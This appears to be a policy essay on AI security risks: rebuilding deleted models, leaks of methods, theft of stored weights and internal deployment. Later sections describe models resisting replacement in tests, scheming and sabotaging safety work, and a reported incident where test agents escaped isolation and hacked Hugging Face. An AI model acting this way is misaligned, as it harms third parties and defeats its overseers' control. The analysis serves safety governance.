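Training methods also improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a developer needs about a sixth as many operations to reach the same capability a year later. If that rate holds for two years, the rebuilding time falls as follows.

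| Time since deletion | Operations needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29 days | 100,000 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 days | 17,000 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 19 hours | 2,800 |

In MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, a weapon gets harder to rebuild the longer its designers have been idle. In this example, the model gets easier to rebuild because someone keeps improving the methods. The developer that deleted the weights need not make those improvements itself, since it can learn from other people's research. If everyone stopped improving the methods, the rebuilding time would stay at 29 days or grow as people forgot what they knew. The last column may matter most to outsiders, because many more organisations become able to build a capability that once required one of the world's largest clusters.

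The calculation leaves out a lot. Engineers have to collect and clean the data before the run, unless they kept it. Chips break down during training, and some runs fail and have to restart. The developer must also take the chips away from other work and would want to test the new model before relying on it. A rival with only a rough description of the method would also need many trial experiments, which could take far longer than the final run.

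The sixfold figure is also an average, and a smaller run might not get the full benefit. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer that measured its gains on very large runs would overestimate how far it could shrink the next run.

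However, 10^26 operations may be too high a starting point. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably fewer. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Training a model with 10^25 operations would take only about three days on the cluster in the example.

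Kaplan's figures cover most of the year's models, so the strongest may still have needed more computation. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) took the figures as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figures are consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. Laws that rely on a computing threshold have a similar weakness. In the example, the model rebuilt after a year would fall below the threshold in California's SB 53. McCandlish says that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026.

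These times are far shorter than their nuclear equivalents. A state that starts with knowledge alone has typically needed about ten years to make significant quantities of fissile material. An AI developer needs chips as well as knowledge, but it already owns or rents them for other purposes. It is therefore closer to a state with a working enrichment plant than to one that has only physicists. The knowledge is worth much less to someone without chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

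### How atomic secrets leaked

A developer that holds only knowledge must also keep others from acquiring it. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord examined how well governments did this during and after the Second World War.

One of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb could be built. Before 1945, scientists disagreed about whether the task would take years or decades, so a government that started a bomb programme risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Proof that a bomb was possible removed most of that risk. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, after its spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima.

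Attempts at secrecy sometimes gave information away. In 1940 Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because the names of leading physicists had disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out certain technical details. The first printing mistakenly mentioned that by-products can build up in a reactor and slow or stop the reaction, and officials removed that sentence from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and noticed the deletion.

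Spies took much more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and several others passed on thousands of pages, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as Los Alamos had, an AI developer's key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

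Ord's own evidence shows why some secrets held. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and decided that it would not work in a reactor. In the United States, Enrico Fermi found that it would, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The Germans never discovered their mistake and depended on heavy water, which was scarce and whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Szilard failed to keep the idea of a chain reaction secret. Once news of nuclear fission spread in January 1939, three scientists or teams arrived at the idea independently within about a week, and the French team published. So silence works best when a rival has made a mistake without knowing it, and does little to hide a step that has become obvious.

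Ord acknowledges that the Soviet successes may have been exceptional. Soviet intelligence already had networks abroad, and many of its recruits sympathised with communism. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time, which made sharing secrets seem less like treason. Ord still expects secrecy to be harder in a commercial setting than in a wartime laboratory.

The effect of a leak also depends on how much work the recipient still has to do. By October 1945 the Soviet Union had a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but it did not test one until 1949. Much of the delay came from having to build reactors and produce the plutonium. An AI company that already had enough chips would not face that delay, so a leaked recipe could erase most of the original developer's lead.

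### How AI capabilities reach other developers

Employees can carry methods to a rival without stealing any files. General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project, expected this problem when his scientists scattered after the war, and he commissioned the Smyth Report partly to make clear what they could and could not discuss. An AI company can ask departing staff to keep its secrets, but they will still remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge alone can save a rival months of experiments.

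Researchers also publish papers, and companies publish results that show what is achievable. Kaplan's post of 4 December included a graph of how well Anthropic's models predict text, in response to similar data that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had shared in November. Both men want such measurements to help companies limit the pace of AI development. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's charts include three unreleased internal models. The November model is clearly stronger than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Rivals learn from such a graph that better models are possible, though they cannot copy the training method from it.

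Unlike these other routes, distillation requires the model's answers. If outsiders can't query the model, they can distil it only from answers that leak or that a partner in a limited release passes on. Withholding a model therefore closes this route fairly well but leaves the others open.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how quickly others can catch up through all these routes and independent research combined. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model with the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. Since 2024, several leading open models have been roughly two to six months behind at release. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry for the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison using only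 cybersecurity tests. Mozilla's estimate uses the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Comparison | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model overall (Raschka) | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model (Raschka) | 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| GLM-5.3, the best open model on cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |

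These lags set a rough limit on how long one company can keep a capability out of circulation by withholding it. If its best internal model is three months ahead of the best public one, and open-weight models are three months behind the public one, anyone could download a model of similar strength after about six months. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so withholding the original after that would do little to prevent misuse.

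The real delay could be longer. Raschka and Barry measure how fast open models catch up with publicly available models. If open developers depend partly on distilling those models, they would take longer to catch up with one that outsiders can't query. A high benchmark score may also exaggerate how useful a model is in practice. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap wider than his figures. A leak would shorten the delay, though.

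A model several months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

### The withheld cryptography findings

A discovery made with an AI model can be dangerous even when nobody outside the company gets access to the model. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies were testing unreleased models at the time. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies reported them to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They have not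 published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries.

Anyone who obtained the findings would not need the models, though an attack might still require skill and a lot of computing power. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and the weaknesses do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards. These are encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, and they use different mathematics.

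Anthropic has published some such findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened a new digital signature scheme called HAWK, and the other affected a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither threatened a system in use, so publishing them carried little immediate risk. The later findings, however, affect cryptography that the internet already depends on.

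Other researchers learned from even a careful announcement that AI can find such weaknesses, and that these ones are not in the post-quantum standards. The two companies could hardly have avoided revealing this, because they also had to persuade organisations to change their encryption. Withholding the details also meant that outsiders could not judge for themselves how serious the problem was. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets.

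The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues against slowing down this kind of research. She supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to repair their systems, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which ciphers are safe. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest declared in the article.

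Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her second point. If both did so within months, a third developer may soon do the same, much as several physicists thought of the chain reaction within a week. But research still carries risk, because each finding is one more secret that a spy or an employee could leak, possibly before any adversary would have discovered it independently. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how quickly defenders use the warning.

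Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If open-weight models took six or seven months to match the unreleased ones at this kind of mathematics, even these two companies would have little time left. That figure comes from general cybersecurity tests, so it is only a rough guide to cryptography. Many other organisations will probably take longer to switch. Switching would not protect messages that someone had already intercepted and stored. If the weaknesses let an attacker recover the old keys, the findings would have to stay secret for as long as those messages remain sensitive.

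## The risk of storing unreleased model weights

A developer that has kept a model's weights can load them onto chips and have the model working within hours, and so can a thief with suitable hardware. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) explains that a thief might prefer an unreleased model because a country that stole only released models would always be months behind. Theft would also spare that country the training, which costs close to $1 billion and takes chips that US export controls aim to keep from rivals. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are using distillation on American models, but distillation doesn't work on a model in storage.

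### Comparing weights with nuclear material

An enrichment plant, a stock of enriched uranium and a finished bomb are all nuclear holdings, but some put their owners much closer to a usable weapon than others. Of the three, the plant is the least like stored weights, because it makes the scarce ingredient. The AI equivalent of the plant is the training cluster, which produces the weights.

Enriched uranium is a better comparison for model weights. It is by far the hardest part of a bomb to get, just as weights are the hardest part of a working model. But a state with enough uranium still needs months to make a weapon. A developer only has to load the weights, so in how soon it could use the model, it is closer to a state with a finished bomb in storage.

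| | Enrichment plant | Enriched uranium | Finished weapon | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the owner can use it | Days to over a year for the material, then months for the weapon | Months | Hours or days | Minutes or hours, given chips |
| Copying | Another plant takes years | Impossible, so the owner must enrich more | Impossible, so the owner must build another | An exact copy takes minutes |
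| Sign of a theft | Thieves can take the designs but hardly the plant | Material is missing | A weapon is missing | Nothing is missing |
| Recovery after a theft | Hard, because designs can be copied | Possible, by seizing the material | Possible, by seizing the weapon | Uncertain, because other copies may exist |

Stored weights are most like a finished nuclear weapon for a developer with chips, but more like stolen uranium for a thief without them, who has the hardest part but still lacks equipment. The only close nuclear parallel to copying weights is stealing a weapon design, and the thief would still need years to build the weapon. The comparison also doesn't account for how much harm a model can do. An unreleased model may be no more dangerous than those the public already has, whereas a warhead is always a weapon.

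A thief needs far fewer chips to run a stolen model than the developer used to train it. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory. Six chips would hold the weights, and a server with eight would leave room for the model's working memory. One such server could run a few instances, perhaps enough to search software for weaknesses. Running thousands of instances as automated researchers would take a large cluster. A shortage of chips therefore limits how widely a thief can use the model more than it prevents the thief from using it.

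### Why copying matters

A one-terabyte file of model weights can cross a 10-gigabit-per-second network link in about 13 minutes. Copying the file leaves the original intact, so checking it won't reveal the theft, whereas a nuclear inspector can weigh a stock of uranium and find that some is missing. The owner of the model has to notice the transfer itself or infer the theft later from what the thief does.

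This leaves a developer very little time to respond. The developer can gain time by limiting how much data may leave the network, since stealing the weights then takes longer. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting unreleased models, reports that Anthropic has such limits but does not give their size.

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
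| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A thief could shorten these times by storing each weight less precisely, which makes the file smaller but usually makes the model slightly worse. A limit also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, but expects the practice to decline.

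Once a copy of the weights has left the developer's systems, the developer has little chance of regaining control of it. Khawam (2026) makes this point about published weights in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Theft may do less damage than publication, because a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. But criminals might sell it, and any leak from the thief would have the same effect as publication.

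### How the risk builds up over time

METR argues that training a model is much less reversible than using one. The risks of using a model end when the use stops, but when a company stops training, the model still exists and someone may steal it. METR therefore wants developers to secure their existing weights before building more powerful models, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it.

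A developer can prevent any later theft by deleting the weights, but this does not undo a theft that has already happened.

Even a small yearly risk of theft adds up when model weights are stored for a long time. If the chance of theft is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one theft in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an assumed 2 per cent a year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent.

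| Assumed yearly chance | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% |

These percentages measure the chance of a theft, not the expected harm. A frontier model stolen in its fifth year of storage will probably be far behind what anyone can download by then. If the harm from a theft halves every year, the expected harm over five years in the 2 per cent case is no greater than that from a chance of just under 4 per cent that someone steals the model while it is new. So the early years of storage matter most, unless the model has a dangerous ability that others don't reproduce.

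The yearly chance of theft is unlikely to stay constant, though, because AI is making attackers more capable. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the typical time between discovering a software weakness and confirming a way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. A developer that keeps training also keeps adding new models to its store, so there is always a recent one to steal, even though the harm from losing any one model falls as it ages.

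In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends that laws count storage as a possible source of catastrophic risk, as California's SB 53 does. It would also class any unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody had used the weights yet.

### Which attackers developers can keep out

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which most of the field now uses to describe security. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, one co-author's security company, the report identified 38 ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

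| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those agencies |

Level 5 is still a goal. A later essay by the report's authors, published by the American think tank IFP, proposed a national sprint towards it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is only a first revision of the requirements for a Level 5 system.

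Developers rarely say which level they have reached. Delaney and Acharya noted that Google did so in 2025, when it described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with level 2. In 2026 Anthropic has mostly published goals and examples of its controls. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's safety policy now requires protection against insiders and recommends level 4 to the industry. But in that policy, Anthropic calls the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers its security plans, "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

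Outside assessments are less reassuring. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays the newspaper's finding that both companies are at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below it. The difference matters because a company below level 3 may not be able to keep out even organised criminals. The rating came from two unnamed people, but it agrees with *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which had put frontier companies at roughly level 3 some months earlier. On either account, a government making a serious effort would have a good chance of stealing an unreleased model.

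### Stronger protection for unreleased models

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security." Each developer would identify the internal models that pose more risk than its best public model and protect those against at least the state hackers in level 4. The developer could leave its other models at the ordinary standard.

A model can belong in the protected group even if it isn't unusually capable. Researchers make "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safeguards, and they train some models to deceive or cheat in order to study that behaviour. They also fine-tune models on biological data to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. These versions may begin as small experiments that nobody evaluates because nobody intends to release them. The essay recommends that developers keep an inventory of every internal model and use an automated check to decide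 which ones need full testing.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, already reflects part of this idea. It requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached "Critical" capability or that OpenAI expects to reach it, whether or not the company plans to release the model. But according to the essay, a model can be riskier than anything public and still fall short of Critical. An untested derivative might also be Critical without anyone knowing.

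Thieves can use a published inventory of unreleased models to learn what to look for. METR admits that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection, but still favours disclosing dangerous capabilities. Developers could largely avoid the problem by giving the details only to a regulator.

Cost is the more common objection. Delaney and Acharya think level 5 would be prohibitively expensive for any single company. They also warn that working on isolated networks would slow research and put off talented staff. But the expense and disruption come mainly from securing models that people are using. Nobody needs a fast connection to a model in storage, so a developer can take it off the network entirely without slowing anyone down. Developers could therefore start with stored weights at little expense.

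Deciding when to end the extra protection is harder. Even after a developer releases a stronger model, the stored one could remain the more dangerous of the two for some time. The public can use the released model only through the developer's filters, while a thief with the stored weights could run them without filters and train away the model's refusals.

Others doubt that companies will do enough voluntarily. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the federal government should treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies grade AI models much as the Department of Energy grades nuclear facilities, with set safeguards for each grade.

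### Two security incidents in October 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint alleges that the engineer, who did not have permission to enter the room, was near it about six times in September and was later filmed checking behind the television. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

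The engineer has pleaded not guilty to intercepting conversations, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026) reports. A judge allowed release on a $1 million bond in November. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for a foreign government, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

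Even if the allegation is true, a recorder in a meeting room would have captured knowledge, not weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can reveal some technical insights, whereas weights are stored in a single digital file. The case is therefore evidence about a danger that would remain even if OpenAI deleted every model it has stored.

The other incident began as an authorised test by Cathedral, a security startup, which used AI agents to look for weaknesses under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to do so. In under 12 hours, the agents reached pay details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). They got in through business software from other companies. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales,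 personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached model weights, source code or customer conversations. The two companies disagree about how serious the breach was, and both have an interest in the answer, because public worry helps Cathedral sell security tools and harms Anthropic.

Anthropic also said that Cathedral tried for several days and failed to break into Anthropic's own software before it tried the outside products, according to 金融界's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). That is mildly reassuring about the systems closest to the weights. But Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, so the test doesn't show what an intruder would have reached by continuing. A young startup's attempt is also weak evidence of what a state intelligence agency could do.

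People don't always need a model's weights to use it without permission. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. A model that is stored but not running can't be used this way.

Such incidents show that outsiders can get into these companies and that employees may be a threat, but we can't infer from them how often weights are stolen. The public hears only about breaches that somebody detects and reports, and a successful theft of weights might go undetected. Similarly, a company that says it has found no sign of theft can speak only for what its monitoring is able to detect.

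Even if companies detected every theft, the absence of known thefts wouldn't settle whether each developer's risk is 2 per cent a year or several times higher. If five developers each stored frontier weights for four years, the chance of no thefts would be about two-thirds at a yearly risk of 2 per cent per developer. At 10 per cent, it would still be about 12 per cent.

### Deleting, encrypting or keeping the weights

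Deleting the weights is the surest protection against future theft, provided the developer also deletes backups and near-equivalent copies. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm the deletion. The developer could usually rebuild a model of similar ability more cheaply later, but it would not be the same model, because random starting weights and small changes in the data or methods lead to different weights and possibly different behaviour. Researchers who want to know why a particular model deceived its users would therefore need the original weights.

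In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep every publicly released model and every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. That wording also covers the unreleased Model 2.

Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping the weights of old models. Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones, and some users value a particular model. More speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic also sees a safety benefit. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other way to object. A model might have less reason to resist replacement if it knew that its weights would be kept.

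In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom argues that Anthropic should not have made its commitment to preserve model weights. He accepts that the reasons for it add up to a considerable case but rejects the safety argument. If people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI model, he argues, they should not have built and deployed that model in the first place. He then imagines that Anthropic discovers, months after a release, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights could then be unacceptably reckless, he argues, because an outsider might steal them or an AI model might copy them out. Anthropic's announcement contains no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

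Developers can reduce the risk without deleting the weights by encrypting them, as OpenAI did with a research model after the Hugging Face attack. A thief who copies an encrypted file cannot use it without the key. The developer can keep the file offline and divide the key among several people, so that no single employee can open it. Destroying every copy of the key later would make all the encrypted copies useless, including any stolen ones.

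Encryption protects a stored model much better than one in use, because someone must decrypt the weights before an ordinary chip can run them. It also means that the developer has to guard a small key instead of a large file, and the key is easier to hide but also easier to carry away. A thief can keep the encrypted file for years in the hope of stealing the key or finding a flaw in the cipher.

A reader who replied to Haggstrom suggested keeping a dangerous model offline for researchers to study and setting a date for its permanent deletion. This makes sense because a theft would do the most harm while the model is new, and much of the research can happen early. The date would work best as a deadline for reviewing whether to delete the model, since a model involved in a serious incident may need longer study. If a version was fine-tuned only to measure how dangerous a model could become,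 it may be worth keeping the test results but not the weights.

Deletion can also come too late if someone has already copied the weights without the developer noticing. Deleting the original would leave the thief with the only copy and defenders with no model on which to test their protections.

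## The risk of running a model only inside its developer

Unlike a stored model, one that runs as an agent inside the company can change files and start other programs, often where the company is building its next model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined what could go wrong there for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They expected companies to use some of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems were in service. Anthropic's Model 2 is on course to be one of these systems.

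### What a model gets inside the company

An agent inside the developer may work on the training code, the computing clusters and the tests that staff use to decide whether the next model is safe, while a customer's agent usually works on the customer's own files. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

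Internal models also tend to run with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Researchers also switch filters off because they can't measure how well a model attacks computers if it refuses to try. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards outside testing that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

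A developer can also run many copies of a model at once on its own clusters and use them to build the model's successor. If the model generates training examples for its successor, a flaw in the model may carry over.

These differences are matters of degree. A bank that lets an agent into its payment systems is also taking a serious risk. But a customer can't normally give an agent access to the developer's weights or training code.

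### Research that speeds itself up out of sight

Stix and colleagues argue that a model that can do AI research may be worth more to an AI company in internal use than on sale, because AI researchers are the company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A better model speeds up research, which produces a better model, and the leading company pulls further ahead. It may then offer less to customers to protect its lead, so outsiders would see less of the most advanced AI while progress was speeding up.

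*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. AI agents might improve the algorithms used to train AI, which would make the next agents better at improving algorithms. Or a model might generate training data, learn from it and become better at generating data.

Either loop accelerates only if each improvement speeds up the next one by more than the harder remaining problems slow it down. Suppose, for illustration, that the first new generation of a model takes six months to build, and each later generation takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took.

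| Time needed, relative to the previous generation | Fifth generation alone | All five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times | 1.4 months | 17 months |
| The same | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 times | 12 months | 45 months |

By the fifth generation in the first row, outsiders used to a new model every six months would have little time to react. In the last row, progress slows even though AI is still doing useful research.

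The best reason to doubt the first row is that speeding up part of the work moves the bottleneck elsewhere. If AI did half of all research tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. Experiments also need chips, and a faster researcher still has to wait for results. Benzinga reports that in August Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. That speed-up doesn't show that each generation of models is shortening the time needed to develop the next.

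Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether either loop would produce rapid improvement. They still want companies to prepare, because most of the safety practices they recommend would take more than two years to put in place. OpenAI cites its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who warned that the possibility of such self-improvement calls for "extreme caution".

The secrecy adds a separate danger that Clymer and colleagues call adaptation lag, in which safety measures and governments fall behind the capabilities they are supposed to manage. In 2025 the American and British government institutes tested models only before external release, so they would not have tested a model kept inside its developer, however fast it improved. Even without an explosive loop, a company that kept two ordinary generations of progress to itself could surprise a government.

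### Models that work against their developer

The second mechanism is loss of control. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They imagine a company that unknowingly puts such a system to work on AI research. The system then gains access to computing power and influence over its successors, and it may replace the safety researchers who would have caught it.

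Clymer and colleagues describe sabotage in more detail. An agent could put harmful material into training data, falsify the results of a safety experiment or fail to report another model's bad behaviour. It could also use chips assigned to an ordinary experiment for its own research, which is in effect an unauthorised internal deployment.

The argument depends on two assumptions: that training can produce a model with hidden goals that last from one task to the next, and that the model can hide those goals from people who control its hardware and can read its records. Critics can fairly reply that a developer has more power over an internal model than over almost anything else it makes. Staff can log every action, compare thousands of copies and switch all of them off.

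URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises a study whose findings lie between these views. METR examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and judged that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust against a company actively trying to shut them down. The models have improved since then, so the second judgement is more likely to be out of date.

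How much control a developer has over a model depends on whether anyone is monitoring it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

### Power in a few hands

In the third mechanism, the model follows instructions and the danger comes from the people giving them. Stix and colleagues suggest that rapid internal progress could let a company gain economic and political power without anyone outside noticing, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

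A small group could gain power from an internal model only if it controlled the model and the model were far better than anything available to others. The group would also need a way to use that capability to gain power, for instance through trading, hacking or political persuasion, before anyone caught up or intervened.

The strongest objection to this argument is competition. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best public ones by a few months, and several companies are close to the frontier. A six-month lead may bring a company large profits without letting it dominate a country. Using such power also tends to leave evidence, and employees talk to reporters, as those at OpenAI and Anthropic did to Axios in November. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first mechanism, the possibility that research speeds itself up and turns a short lead into a long one.

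A narrower version of this risk depends on fewer assumptions. Even at a developer with only a modest lead over its competitors, one executive or employee could misuse an advanced model for fraud or espionage if nobody reviewed what the model was doing.

Protecting against theft can make this problem worse. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting each internal system to staff who need it, perhaps with security clearances. This would reduce the number of people who could steal or leak the model, but also the number who could notice a colleague misusing it. Stix and colleagues also propose two oversight bodies within each company, one to supervise decisions about internal deployment and another to monitor. They also want companies to tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do.

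### The Hugging Face incident

The main real-world test of these arguments was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack primarily to a research model that the company never meant to release. The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model at the time. Researchers had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it.

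The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR found that some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents given these tasks rarely gave up. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they exploited flaws in the surrounding software to get past both restrictions.

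METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores.

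The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. The agents also broke into a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

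The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet, and a team inside OpenAI sees forbidden access at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage and finds that agents have taken over an internal service |
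| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
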